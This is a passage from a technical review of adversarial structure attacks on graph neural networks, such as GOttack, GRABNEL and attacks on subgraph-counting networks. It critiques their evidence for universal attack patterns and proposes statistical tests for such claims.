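- Orbit 15 is either end of a five-node chain.
- Orbit 18 is the tip of the handle of a fork. In a fork, a chain a–b–c ends in a node c that has two more neighbours, d and e, and the tip is a.
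- Orbit 19 is the end of either prong of the fork, d or e.
- Orbit 22 is any outer node of a five-node star.

Alom and colleagues describe each node with an orbit count vector, which lists how many graphlets the node belongs to in each of the 73 positions, or orbits. They then label the node with the two orbits that have the largest counts, breaking ties arbitrarily. The order of the two orbits doesn't matter. A node whose largest counts are for orbits 15 and 18 belongs to category 1518.

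For example, suppose node x has a single neighbour, y, and y is linked to a hub h. The hub has ten other neighbours, each of which has two further neighbours of its own. A five-node chain that starts at x runs through y and h, then to one of ten nodes, then to one of two, so there are $10 \cdot 2 = 20$ such chains. A fork with its tip at x uses two of the hub's ten other neighbours as prongs, so there are $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ such forks.

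| Position | Orbit | Count for x | Count for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a four-node chain | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| End of a five-node chain | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Tip of a fork's handle | 18 | 45 | 10 |
| End of a fork's prong | 19 | 0 | 180 |
| Outer node of a five-node star | 22 | 0 | 120 |

Node x is in category 1518, while y, one step closer to the hub, is in category 1922. The category thus depends heavily on how far a node is from a hub. A hub has very many forks and stars around it, because the number of ways to choose two or three of its neighbours grows much faster than the number of neighbours.

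### Do existing attacks favour category 1518?

Alom and colleagues say that well-known gradient-based attacks mostly choose nodes in category 1518, and they call this a universal attack strategy. For each attack, the table compares the category's percentage of all nodes with its percentage of the nodes chosen for the first edit. BlogCatalog is a network of 5,196 bloggers in which only 40% of links join nodes with the same label.

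| Graph | Share of all nodes | Nettack | FGA | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 51.0 |
| Citeseer | 22.0 | 51.6 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Pol.Blogs | 9.4 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| PubMed | 20.1 | 25.0 | – | – |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3 | 2.5 | – | – |

On Cora and Pol.Blogs, all three attacks chose the category far more often than expected from its share of all nodes. That share is a reasonable baseline because nearly all the edits available to these attacks are additions.

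The preference for 1518 nodes is not universal, however. On PubMed, Nettack selected them only slightly more often than chance. Its strongest preference there was for category 1618, which made up 2.2% of the nodes but 22.5% of the selections. FGA selected 1518 nodes slightly less often than chance on Citeseer, and on Pol.Blogs it made most of its first selections from category 1819. On BlogCatalog, there was no preference for 1518 nodes in the first edit, although their share of the selections rose to 22.5% in the second.

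Defining the categories by a node's two largest orbit counts is also a problem. Raw counts favour orbits that are frequent throughout a graph, so the largest two may be a poor guide to what is unusual about the node. The 73 orbits form 2,628 possible pairs, yet three categories cover half of Cora's nodes, and one category covers 62% of BlogCatalog's. Dividing each count by the graph's average for that orbit would show which orbits are unusually frequent for a node.

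Frequency also influenced which orbits the attack used. Other orbits, such as 19, 27 and 39, fit the idea of an outlying position equally well, but Alom and colleagues say they left these out mainly because they are rare. This is a sensible reason for an attacker, who needs enough candidates, but it is unrelated to how vulnerable a network is to each position.

Comparing 1518 nodes with other nodes of the same degree would be even more informative. Earlier studies found that several attacks tend to select poorly connected nodes with suitable features, and the category may partly reflect that tendency.

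### How GOttack works

GOttack first counts the orbits of every node, which it has to do only once per graph. Then, for each target, it does the following:

1. It lists the nodes in category 1518.
2. It computes how flipping the target's link to each of them would change the surrogate loss, the same measure that Nettack uses.
3. It makes the flip with the highest loss and repeats the search until it has used up the budget.

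GOttack fixes the category of candidate nodes in advance, but its choice within that category depends on the target, so the actual edits are not universal. Category 1518 contains about 596 of the 2,485 nodes in the version of Cora used here, so knowing the category provides only about 2 of the 11.3 bits needed to single out a partner for a target.

Restricting the search might weaken the attack only slightly even if the category were meaningless. If an attacker kept a random 24% of the nodes as candidates, the chance that at least one of the ten best partners for a target remained among them would be $1 - 0.76^{10} \approx 94\%$. Results close to Nettack's are therefore not evidence that the category matters.

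### Success rates and running time

Alom and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on 40 targets per run, chosen as in the original Nettack experiments, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives misclassification rates in percent after one flip, with GOttack's rate before the slash and the highest rate among Nettack, FGA, SGA, PR-BCD and random edits after it. GIN is a GNN that adds up the values of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them.

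| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 42 / 41 | 59 / 61 | 37 / 57 |
| Citeseer | 46 / 46 | 61 / 66 | 57 / 57 |
| Pol.Blogs | 41 / 42 | 29 / 35 | 15 / 35 |
| BlogCatalog | 22 / 33 | 52 / 51 | 63 / 65 |
| PubMed | 57 / 57 | 52 / 52 | 55 / 52 |

They count GOttack as the best attack in seven of the 15 cases. In six of these, it leads by less than one percentage point, while the standard deviations between runs are mostly several points. GOttack's "overall rate" of 52.1%, compared with 47.0% for Nettack, is a median. The mean is 45.9% for GOttack, 44.8% for Nettack and 46.3% for SGA, so the ranking depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

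GOttack does better with larger budgets, especially against GraphSAGE. With five flips, it fooled GraphSAGE on 92% of targets in Cora, compared with 77% for Nettack. On Citeseer it reached 97%, although PR-BCD reached 99%. It did worse than PR-BCD against GIN on Cora, with 64% compared with 83%. GOttack's average success rate over all budgets and undefended models was 58%, one point more than PR-BCD and SGA, and it had the highest rate in 28 of 65 combinations of graph, model and budget.

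The paper's main claim is that GOttack has the highest average misclassification rate over 155 such tasks, although many of the tasks share graphs and models, so they are not independent. Defences reduce this advantage. Alom and colleagues ran GOttack, Nettack and SGA against four defended models on four graphs, with budgets of one to five flips. Over these 80 tasks, GOttack's misclassification rate averaged 42%, compared with 43% for Nettack and 44% for SGA. SGA was the best attack in 17 of the 20 tasks on MedianGCN, which replaces the average over neighbours with a median. GOttack did better against GCORN, another defence, with the highest rate in seven of ten tasks.

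According to the abstract, GOttack also takes about 55% as long as the fastest competing model, but this figure matches only one comparison, with Nettack on BlogCatalog.

| Time in seconds | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs | BlogCatalog | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOttack | 48 | 42 | 140 | 512 | 247 |
| Nettack | 60 | 46 | 175 | 917 | 244 |
| FGA | 56 | 42 | 165 | 223 | 534 |
| PR-BCD | 242 | 211 | 211 | 259 | 240 |
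| SGA | 32 | 41 | 164 | 336 | 68 |

GOttack was the fastest attack only on Pol.Blogs, and SGA was faster on the other four graphs. On BlogCatalog, counting the orbits took 471 seconds, nearly as long as the total time reported for the attack. An attacker with many targets could count the orbits once and reuse the counts, because they don't depend on the target.

### Other categories and other shortlists

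To test whether category 1518 is special, Alom and colleagues also restricted the attack to categories 1819, 1519 and 1922. All three did worse on average. With one flip, their average success rates were between 35% and 37%, compared with 43% for category 1518 on the same three graphs. With five flips, they were between 45% and 50%, compared with 69% for category 1518.

The categories differ in size. On Cora, 1518 has about twice as many nodes as 1819, so its best candidate would tend to be better by chance alone. The comparison is fairer on Citeseer, where 1518 and 1519 are nearly the same size, at 22.0% and 21.2% of the nodes. The table gives the misclassification rates on Citeseer in percent, first with one flip and then with five.

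| Candidates | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1518 | 46, 78 | 61, 97 | 57, 76 |
| Category 1519 | 45, 76 | 55, 63 | 39, 44 |
| All nodes (Nettack) | 46, 76 | 66, 74 | 57, 74 |

The choice of category makes almost no difference against the GCN but a large difference against GraphSAGE and GIN. On GraphSAGE, the shortlist even beats the unrestricted search by 23 points with five flips. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the category matters, but it is hard to explain because the attack scores its candidates on a GCN. The paper gives no reason why the category should matter more for the other two models.

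The shortlist did not, however, help a different optimiser, PR-BCD, to find better edits. When Alom and colleagues combined their shortlist with PR-BCD and attacked a GCN, the misclassification rate, averaged over the five budgets, fell from 63% to 61% on Cora and from 63% to 58% on Citeseer. They attribute this to the way PR-BCD samples blocks of possible links.

The paper does not report the most useful control, a random set of candidates of the same size. Its random baseline is not a substitute, because it flips links between random pairs of nodes without using the surrogate loss to choose them. The paper also does not test linking targets to random members of category 1518, which would measure the effect of position without any per-target computation.

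### The explanation from remoteness

Alom and colleagues argue that the attack works because it connects the target to distant nodes. On a homophilous graph, such nodes tend to have different labels from the target. Orbits 15 and 18 are supposed to identify them, and a theorem about random walks is meant to support this. A random walker moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and the hitting time $H(v,w)$ is the expected number of steps a walker starting at $v$ takes to first reach $w$. According to the theorem, nodes in orbits 15 and 18 have longer hitting times from any target than other nodes, which makes them the best candidates for connecting the target to remote parts of the graph.

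The proof in the appendix starts with a node $w$ that has only one neighbour, $z$. A walker can reach $w$ only through $z$, so $H(v,w) > H(v,z)$. This step is correct, but it compares $w$ only with its own neighbour, not with nodes elsewhere. The inequality also holds for any other node with one neighbour, including the outer nodes of an isolated star, which are in orbit 22. The proof then refers to an upper bound of order $n^2$ for regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours. A connected regular graph that contains a node with one neighbour has only two nodes, so the bound can't apply to the case the proof describes.

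The theorem as stated is false if orbits 15 and 18 mean category 1518, as they do in the attack. Suppose we take two copies of the example graph and merge their x nodes into one. Node x now has two neighbours and lies halfway between two hubs. It is still in category 1518, because it is the end of 40 five-node chains and the tip of 90 forks, and no other count exceeds 20. A walker who starts at one hub needs 124 steps on average to reach x, but 379 to reach a given one of the ten branching nodes around the other hub, which are in category 1922. A 1518 node can therefore be in the middle of a graph and easier to reach than nodes in other categories.

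Even a correct theorem about hitting times would not establish that these nodes mislead a classifier. Whether they do depends on which nodes' features reach the target after the edit. Alom and colleagues measured this on Cora by counting how many nodes with the target's label, and how many with other labels, entered the target's two-link neighbourhood. The values below are averages over the seven classes.

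| Category of the new neighbour | Added nodes with a different label | Added nodes with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 1518 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1519 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 1819 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 1922 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Category 1518 has the lowest number in the middle column, but it should have the highest if it worked by bringing in differently labelled nodes. The figures better fit the explanation that its nodes' own features count for more in a GCN, because these nodes bring fewer neighbours with them, which suggests that they have fewer links.

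They also report that the attack shortened the target's average distance to nodes with other labels by 0.03 links and to nodes with the same label by 0.02. The difference between these two changes, 0.01 links, is too small to explain much, and the paper gives no standard errors for it.

### The 2026 re-test and heterophilous graphs

A later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who include all four GOttack authors, criticises the original evaluations of GOttack and other attacks for using fixed settings for the attacked models, neglecting well-connected nodes when choosing targets, and not using different random splits of the data. The benchmark avoids all three problems. It uses five splits, and its 50 targets include the ten highest-degree nodes.

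Under these conditions, GOttack's poisoning rate against a GCN with one flip was 33% on Cora, 34% on Citeseer and 36% on PubMed, compared with 42%, 46% and 57% in the original paper. The targets differed from those in the paper, so the lower rates do not mean that the original numbers were wrong. The comparison with Nettack is more informative because both attacks had the same targets. Nettack's rates were 33%, 36% and 34%, again almost the same as GOttack's.

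GOttack's lead at larger budgets did not carry over to other comparisons. On Cora, Nettack had the highest poisoning rate in 14 of 20 combinations of model and budget, and five other attacks, including GOttack, shared the remaining six. Against eight defences on the three homophilous graphs, Nettack had an average rank of 2.1 among the seven attacks, and GOttack came second with 3.8.

The benchmark also includes L¹D-RND, a deliberately simple attack that chooses nodes by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. It did poorly against ordinary models on homophilous graphs, but it was the best attack against the GRAND defence in 26 of 30 tasks.

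Heterophilous graphs, where a node's neighbours often have different labels already, are a natural test of the explanation from remoteness. The original paper includes BlogCatalog, where GOttack was not the best attack against a GCN at any budget. Ngo and colleagues added two networks of Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon. The table shows a GCN's misclassification rates, in percent, for evasion with one flip.

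| Attack | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| L¹D-RND | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| GOttack | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| Nettack | 1.9 | 3.1 |

GOttack does far worse than the three strongest attacks and about as well as the simple baseline, whose results vary widely between runs. It does much better than Nettack, though both use the same surrogate loss. Category 1518 may contain useful nodes that Nettack's search misses on these graphs. But Nettack also discards edits that would change the degree distribution too much, whereas GOttack selects its candidates by orbit. Running Nettack without its degree test would show how much of the gap comes from that restriction.

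## Adversarial changes to whole graphs and their subgraph counts

Graph classification is the closest parallel to image classification. Each input is a separate graph, such as a molecule, so editing one graph does not affect the prediction for any other. An attacker can choose an edit using one set of graphs and test it on new ones, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with photographs. A universal edit would still have to be a rule, such as creating the same small subgraph in each graph. Nearly all published attacks on graph classifiers compute new edits for every graph, so most of the evidence for such a rule comes from what those edits have in common.

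### Attacking a classifier through queries

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, attack a classifier without knowing its weights or training data. Their attack, GRABNEL, submits edited graphs to the classifier and reads the class probabilities it returns. It chooses one edge flip at a time:

1. It tries a few random flips and records how far each one moves the classifier towards a wrong label.
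2. It fits a simple regression that predicts this effect from the kinds of neighbourhood the edited graph contains.
3. It uses the regression to find a promising flip, submits the result to the classifier and updates the regression.
4. If the label hasn't changed after a set number of queries, it keeps the best flip and starts looking for the next.

The regression is Bayesian, so it also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. This lets the attack try flips with uncertain effects as well as those that look promising.

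The table gives accuracy in percent on four standard graph datasets without an attack, after a random search that tries many edits on each graph, and after GRABNEL. The number of flips allowed is for a graph of average size.

| Collection | Average links | Flips allowed | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 66 | 5 | 50.5 / 47.4 / 45.2 | 48.9 / 40.4 / 38.2 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 46 | 71.7 / 19.5 / 10.8 | 70.5 / 23.2 / 10.7 |
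| COLLAB | 2,458 | 167 | 79.7 / 67.0 / 35.4 | 80.8 / 73.0 / 57.3 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 595 | 18 | 45.2 / 32.8 / 23.7 | 48.4 / 42.8 / 29.3 |

On PROTEINS, GRABNEL changed about 85% of both networks' correct predictions, but it was allowed almost two thirds as many flips as a typical graph has links. Random search changed 73% of the GCN's correct predictions. A version of random search that also adds flips one at a time, keeping the best at each stage, lowered the GCN's accuracy to 10.1%, slightly below GRABNEL's result. An attack allowed this many flips evidently doesn't need to find special ones.

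Smaller budgets are more informative. When Wan and colleagues allowed only one or two flips in a typical PROTEINS graph, GRABNEL lowered the GCN's accuracy to 52.6% and the one-at-a-time random search lowered it to 60.5%. The choice of flip matters here, but even the random search tries many edits on each graph and keeps those that work. The right baseline for a universal rule would be a single random edit per graph, which should do much less damage.

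### Patterns in the edits

Wan and colleagues describe several patterns in the edits but do not count how often they occur. In one pattern, edits cluster together and often share an end node. GRABNEL's search may encourage this, because it generates new candidates by taking the best flips so far, keeping one end and changing the other. As further evidence of clustering, they point out that the attack on PROTEINS worked just as well when new links could only join nodes at most two links apart. But that rule limits the length of each new link, not the distance between edits.

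Two other patterns largely reflect which edits the attack was allowed to make. In one experiment, a classifier had to count the separate pieces in a graph, and the attack could add or remove one link as long as the actual number of pieces stayed the same. A link added under this rule must join two nodes that are already connected by a path, so it always closes a ring. Wan and colleagues report that the added links often formed rings and suggest that rings were unfamiliar to the classifier, but the rule would produce rings either way.

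In another experiment, GRABNEL attached new accounts to Twitter discussions to mislead a fake-news detector. The new accounts almost never linked directly to the original tweet. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that poorly connected nodes are a weak point, but in a discussion with 20 accounts, a random link would reach the original tweet only 5% of the time.

On IMDB-M, attacks on the GCN tended to break up communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. The attacks did this by adding links between communities or deleting links inside them. Attacks on the GIN tended to strengthen communities by doing the opposite.

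Random flips would produce much of the GCN pattern. In a graph with clear communities, most existing links lie inside communities and most missing links lie between them. Flipping a random pair therefore usually weakens the communities, whatever the classifier. The GIN pattern goes against this tendency, so it is better evidence that the classifier itself affects the pattern. This may be because GIN adds up the values of each node's neighbours, so every extra link inside a community increases the total, while a GCN's normalisation cancels much of this effect.

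If the reversal is real, no rule based on communities can work in the same direction against both networks. An attack that merges communities might fool a GCN and make a GIN more confident. At most, both networks might be sensitive to the same region of the graph, and an attacker would still have to know which network they were attacking before deciding whether to add or delete links there. Applying the edits computed for the GCN to the GIN would test this directly, but Wan and colleagues do not report such a test.

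### Networks that count subgraphs

It is hard to know whether an edit to a real protein graph or social network has changed its true label. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this problem by attacking graph neural networks trained to count small subgraphs, since an exact algorithm gives the correct count after every edit.

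Ordinary message-passing networks can't do this task. For example, a GCN can't distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes if the nodes have no features, because every node has two neighbours in both graphs. Campi and colleagues therefore use PPGN and I²-GNN, which are more powerful. In theory, PPGN can count patterns of three nodes and I²-GNN can count patterns of four. This only means that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

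The experiments used 5,000 random graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes in the same community were linked with probability 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the community, and nodes in different communities with probability 0.1. Each design was trained five times from different random starting weights, and each trained model was attacked on 100 test graphs whose subgraphs it had counted correctly.

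An edited graph counts as adversarial if it meets three conditions:

- the model's answer for the original graph, rounded to the nearest integer, is correct;
- its rounded answer for the edited graph is wrong;
- the error before rounding has more than doubled.

The third condition excludes cases where the model was already close to a mistake. For instance, if its prediction moves from 0.4 above the true count to 0.6 above it, rounding now gives the wrong number, but the error has grown by only half.

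Campi and colleagues considered three spaces of edited graphs. The constrained space contains every graph within the edit budget, whatever its subgraph count. The count-preserving space contains only the graphs whose count is unchanged. The subgraph-preserving space also requires the copies of the pattern to be the same as before.

A small graph shows the difference between the last two. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and node 4 is linked to node 3. The graph contains two induced paths of three nodes, 2–3–4 and 1–3–4. Deleting the link between 2 and 3 destroys the first path but creates 2–1–3, so the count remains two.

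In the constrained space, the attack uses greedy search like Nettack, but maximises the counting error. In the other two spaces it uses beam search, which keeps the ten best edited graphs at each step instead of one. Flipping an edge can only affect copies of the pattern that contain both of its endpoints, so the algorithm recounts only the nearby part of the graph.

### Success and transfer between seeds

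The budgets were 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the average number of links, or roughly one to 18 flips. The table gives the success rate averaged over this range, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value after the slash is the rate for the edited graphs on models of the same design with other seeds. A chordal cycle is a ring of four nodes with one diagonal.

| Edits allowed | Network | Triangle | 4-cycle | Chordal cycle |
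|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any within the budget | PPGN | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Any within the budget | I²-GNN | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.46 |
| Count-preserving | PPGN | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Count-preserving | I²-GNN | 0 / 0 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.10 |
| Subgraph-preserving | PPGN | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.59 |
| Subgraph-preserving | I²-GNN | 0 / 0 | 0.66 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.08 |

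The paper gives PPGN's last transfer rate for triangles as 0.50, almost certainly a misprint for 0.05. Adding a link can't destroy a triangle and deleting a link can't create one, so the two restricted spaces are identical for triangles and should give the same result.

PPGN's theoretical guarantee covers only three-node patterns, so its failures on four-node patterns don't contradict the theory. I²-GNN's failures, however, show that it learned less in training than its design allows. On 4-cycles, for example, the attack succeeded in most cases even when it had to keep every existing 4-cycle and create no new ones.

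Transfer weakens as the restrictions on edits get tighter. For I²-GNN on 4-cycles, the transfer rate is 72% of the original success rate when any edit is allowed, but only 35% in the subgraph-preserving space. The models may share some failures because all five learned from the same kind of graph and do badly on graphs with unusual counts.

A separate experiment supports this explanation. Campi and colleagues trained PPGN on sparse random graphs of ten nodes and tested it on dense ones. Its average error in counting triangles rose from 0.006 to 2.98, while a model trained on the dense graphs had an error of 0.009. Retraining only the final layers on dense graphs reduced the error to 0.059, so the problem was largely in how the network converted its internal representation into a count.

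The results show that edited graphs transfer between models with the same architecture but different random seeds. They do not show transfer between architectures, because Campi and colleagues did not test PPGN's edited graphs on I²-GNN or I²-GNN's on PPGN. They also do not show that one edit works on many graphs, because the search starts again for every graph.

### Testing for shared structure

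To find out what the successful attacks had in common, Campi and colleagues took the edited graphs that fooled all five models and compared them with the corresponding clean graphs. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{edited}} - \bar{x}_{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{edited}}^2/n_{\text{edited}} + s_{\text{clean}}^2/n_{\text{clean}}}} .$$

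Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its size. In the constrained space they tested the number of copies of the pattern, and in the count-preserving space they tested the number of links. They left out cases with fewer than 25 successful graphs.

The table lists selected p-values at each budget. A 3-star is a node with three neighbours that are not linked to one another, and a tailed triangle is the four-node graph in the example above.

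| What the test compares | Network and pattern | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern count | PPGN, 4-cycle | 0.87 | 0.32 | $2.8\times10^{-9}$ | $1.3\times10^{-116}$ |
| Pattern count | PPGN, tailed triangle | 0.0095 | $7.0\times10^{-11}$ | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 0.062 |
| Pattern count | I²-GNN, triangle | – | – | $2.1\times10^{-24}$ | $2.2\times10^{-103}$ |
| Number of links | PPGN, 3-star | 0.89 | $7.3\times10^{-12}$ | $5.0\times10^{-37}$ | $7.4\times10^{-147}$ |
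| Number of links | PPGN, triangle | – | – | – | 0.51 |
| Number of links | I²-GNN, 3-star | 0.69 | $7.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-20}$ | $3.8\times10^{-110}$ |

Campi and colleagues conclude that almost all the shifts are statistically significant at budgets of 10% or more, and report that the successful graphs tended to have more links than the clean ones. The smallest p-values would remain significant after any correction for the 74 tests in the two tables, so the averages clearly shifted.

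But a shift in the average count does not show that the edits share a subgraph. The test counts copies of the pattern the model was trained to count. The attack could add links in a completely different arrangement in every graph and still raise the average number of 4-cycles. A test for a shared subgraph would have to examine the edited links themselves and measure whether they form the same shape unusually often.

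Random edits would also shift the averages. If each community has ten nodes, a graph has on average

$$45\,(0.2+0.3+0.4) + 300 \cdot 0.1 = 70.5$$

links among its 435 pairs of nodes. About 84% of pairs are therefore unlinked, and a uniformly random flip adds a link 84% of the time. With the largest budget, 18 random flips add about $18\,(0.84 - 0.16) \approx 12$ links net. They also raise the average number of triangles from about 21 to 31, a difference that a t-test on a few dozen graphs would easily detect. Campi and colleagues do not compare their attacks with random edits of the same size, so a tiny p-value may show only that the attack flipped many pairs in a sparse graph.

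The search may also be more likely to consider some pairs of nodes than others. To save time, it can examine a random sample of flips, choosing each pair with probability proportional to the sum of its nodes' squared degrees. A pair of nodes with eight links each would be about seven times as likely to be sampled as a pair with three each. Any preference for well-connected nodes could come from this sampling, so a random control would have to use the same weights.

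The 84% figure is the wrong baseline for the tests on the number of links, because those edits had to preserve the subgraph count. The share of additions among the permitted flips depends on the pattern. For triangles, the probabilities used to generate the graphs imply that about 210 of the 435 possible flips preserve the count, close to the 205 that Campi and colleagues measured. About 86% of these flips are additions, so the baseline for the first flip is still close to 84%. For 3-stars, only about 12 flips preserve the count, and the share of additions among them could be very different.

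Without a baseline, a large p-value such as PPGN's 0.51 for triangles can also mislead, by suggesting that nothing happened. Random count-preserving flips should also add around 12 links at this budget. The number of links varies between graphs with a standard deviation of about 7, so that shift would be highly significant even with 25 graphs per group. If the attack used its whole budget, it must have added far fewer links than random edits would have, which may be a real pattern that the test can't show.

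That inference assumes that the two groups contain the same graphs before and after editing, but another p-value makes this doubtful. For PPGN and chordal cycles, the p-value for the number of links at a budget of 1% is $5.2\times10^{-5}$. At this budget the attack can make about one flip, which changes the number of links by at most one. Even with all 500 attacked graphs in each group, a difference of one link would give a p-value of only about 0.03.

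Welch's test is also poorly suited to these data because it treats each edited graph and its clean original as independent, although they form a pair. Suppose 25 graphs gain two links on average, with a standard deviation of one. A paired test gives $t = 10$, whereas Welch's test can give about 1 if the number of links varies widely between graphs. Welch's test can therefore miss small but consistent effects, which makes the large p-values at low budgets hard to interpret.

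Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The edited graphs included more extreme counts, both high and low, than the clean ones. This could explain why the p-value for tailed triangles rises to 0.062 at the largest budget after being tiny at smaller ones.

### Edits that work on many graphs

No published attack seems to make the same edit in every graph and mislead a graph classifier trained on clean data. The 2022 survey *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* describes GUA as the first universal attack on graphs and says there is considerable room for further work. Recent robustness studies still use attacks that choose edits separately for each graph. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) uses three such attacks on graph classifiers, and *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial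 Graph Prompting* (2026) uses a PGD attack on seven collections of molecules.

Some newer attacks come closer to universal perturbations. *PEANUT* (2026) describes a method that adds virtual nodes to a graph without using gradients or a surrogate model, and tests it on node-level and graph-level tasks. The procedure is the same for every graph, but it aims to change each graph's representation as much as possible, so the perturbation presumably varies between graphs. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) studies triggers in molecules, but the attacker also poisons the training data. The paper considers whether the edited graphs are chemically plausible, a condition that a universal edit for molecules would also have to meet.

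The closest evidence comes from research on explaining predictions. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the classifier's prediction. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) looks for a small set of example graphs with the desired label, chosen so that most inputs are close to at least one of them. Two inputs can be close to the same example and still need different edits to reach it.

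In *COMRECGC*, Fournier and Medya (2025) look for shared edits instead. They use a separate network to represent each graph as a list of 64 numbers, and describe an edit by the difference between the graph's lists before and after it. Two edits count as the same if both differences lie within 0.02 of a common vector. This is much like adding one vector $v$ to many images, except that the common vector does not specify which atoms or bonds to change.

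They applied the method to a GCN that classified 80% of test molecules correctly as mutagenic or not. One shared edit removed an NO₂ group, which changed the prediction from mutagenic to non-mutagenic. Ten shared edits together covered 39.4% of the input molecules, and 100 covered about 52%. The best single edit must therefore cover between 4% and 39%, compared with fooling rates of 78% to 94% for single universal perturbations of images in 2016.

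Coverage was lower on the other three collections, at 15% to 26% with ten edits. It may overstate how well the edits would work on new graphs, because Fournier and Medya selected the edits for their coverage of the same graphs. They also did not require the edited molecules to be chemically possible.

These edits are also not necessarily adversarial. NO₂ groups are a well-known cause of mutagenicity, so removing one may make the molecule harmless and the new prediction correct.

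An edit that works on one classifier may also fail on another. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) tested several explanation methods on the same kind of molecules, replacing only the classifier. The share of predictions that the edits changed fell from 98.4% to 68.8% for one method and from 82.0% to 62.2% for another. These methods recomputed their edits for the new classifier, so a fixed edit would probably do worse.

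In node classification, a model with a shared representation allows a more direct test. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, study graph foundation models, which convert different graphs into a common internal format. They computed one vector on Cora and added it unchanged to the representations of nodes in PubMed. When the vector's direction was unrestricted, it lowered accuracy by 76% of its original value on Cora but by 6% on PubMed, where it did no better than a random vector. When they restricted it to 16 directions that the graphs shared, accuracy fell by 51% on Cora and 22% on PubMed.

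The shared format gives graphs common coordinates, which they normally lack, and a single vector then has some effect on a second graph. But Kumar and Mishra added the vector inside the model, so the result does not show that an attacker could produce the same effect by changing links.

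## How to test whether a structural pattern is universal

Calling a structural pattern universal can mean three things: attacks use it more often than expected by chance, imposing it causes errors on new targets, or it causes errors across many graphs and models. Each claim needs its own null hypothesis because one can be true while the others are false. For example, an attack may keep choosing a pattern because of a bias in its search, even if imposing that pattern directly causes no errors.

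| Claim | Null hypothesis | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| Over-representation: adversarial edits contain the pattern unusually often | The attack chooses the pattern as often as a random choice among its eligible edits would | A target with all its edits |
| Effect: imposing the pattern causes errors on fresh targets | The pattern causes no more errors than other edits of the same size | A target, or a complete run of the attack |
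| Generality: the effect holds across graphs and models | On a new graph, the pattern is as likely to do worse than the control as better | A graph |

### The procedure

A study could test all three claims as follows:

1. Choose the pattern on one set of data and write down the exact rule, including where to place the pattern and how to break ties.
2. Before looking at the test data, decide on the budget, the measure of success and the controls.
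3. Apply the rule to targets that played no part in choosing it, preferably in other graphs.
4. Attack the same targets with random eligible edits and with the best simple rule, using the same number of flips each time.
5. For each graph, report the difference in error rates with a 95% interval as well as a p-value.

Separate test data matter because a pattern chosen for its success on one dataset will usually do less well on another. Zang and colleagues separated the data within each graph. On Cora, they computed GUA's anchors from 140 training nodes and measured its success rate on 1,000 others. A second graph would be a stricter test, since nodes in the same graph can share neighbours and are classified by the same trained network.

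The choice of control can matter even more. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for several ways of choosing the same number of anchors, though random selection matches that number only on average.

| Anchors | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| Random nodes from the 10% with the most links | 26.7 | 51.7 | 17.3 |
| Random nodes of one class | 62.6 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
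| The most confidently classified nodes of one class | 79.6 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| GUA | 84.2 | 77.1 | 43.1 |

On Cora, GUA beats random nodes by 62 points. Taking all the anchors from one class accounts for 41 of those points, and choosing high-confidence nodes adds another 17.

Choosing well-connected nodes instead of random ones nearly doubles the success rate on Citeseer, while degree makes no difference on Pol.Blogs. Random nodes are a weak control for the Citeseer result because the well-connected nodes may mostly belong to one or two classes. Comparing them with poorly connected nodes of the same classes would show whether degree itself matters.

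### Testing for over-representation

In an invented example, an attack adds 100 links, and 45 of the new neighbours belong to a category that holds 30% of the eligible nodes. If the attack chose at random, the expected number would be 30, and the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{0.45 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.30 \cdot 0.70 / 100}} \approx 3.3 .$$

The attack uses the category 1.5 times as often as expected. An excess this large would occur by chance about once in 900 tries. The 95% interval for the category's share of the edits runs from about 36% to 55%. If the category held 45% of the eligible nodes, the same 45 edits would show no excess.

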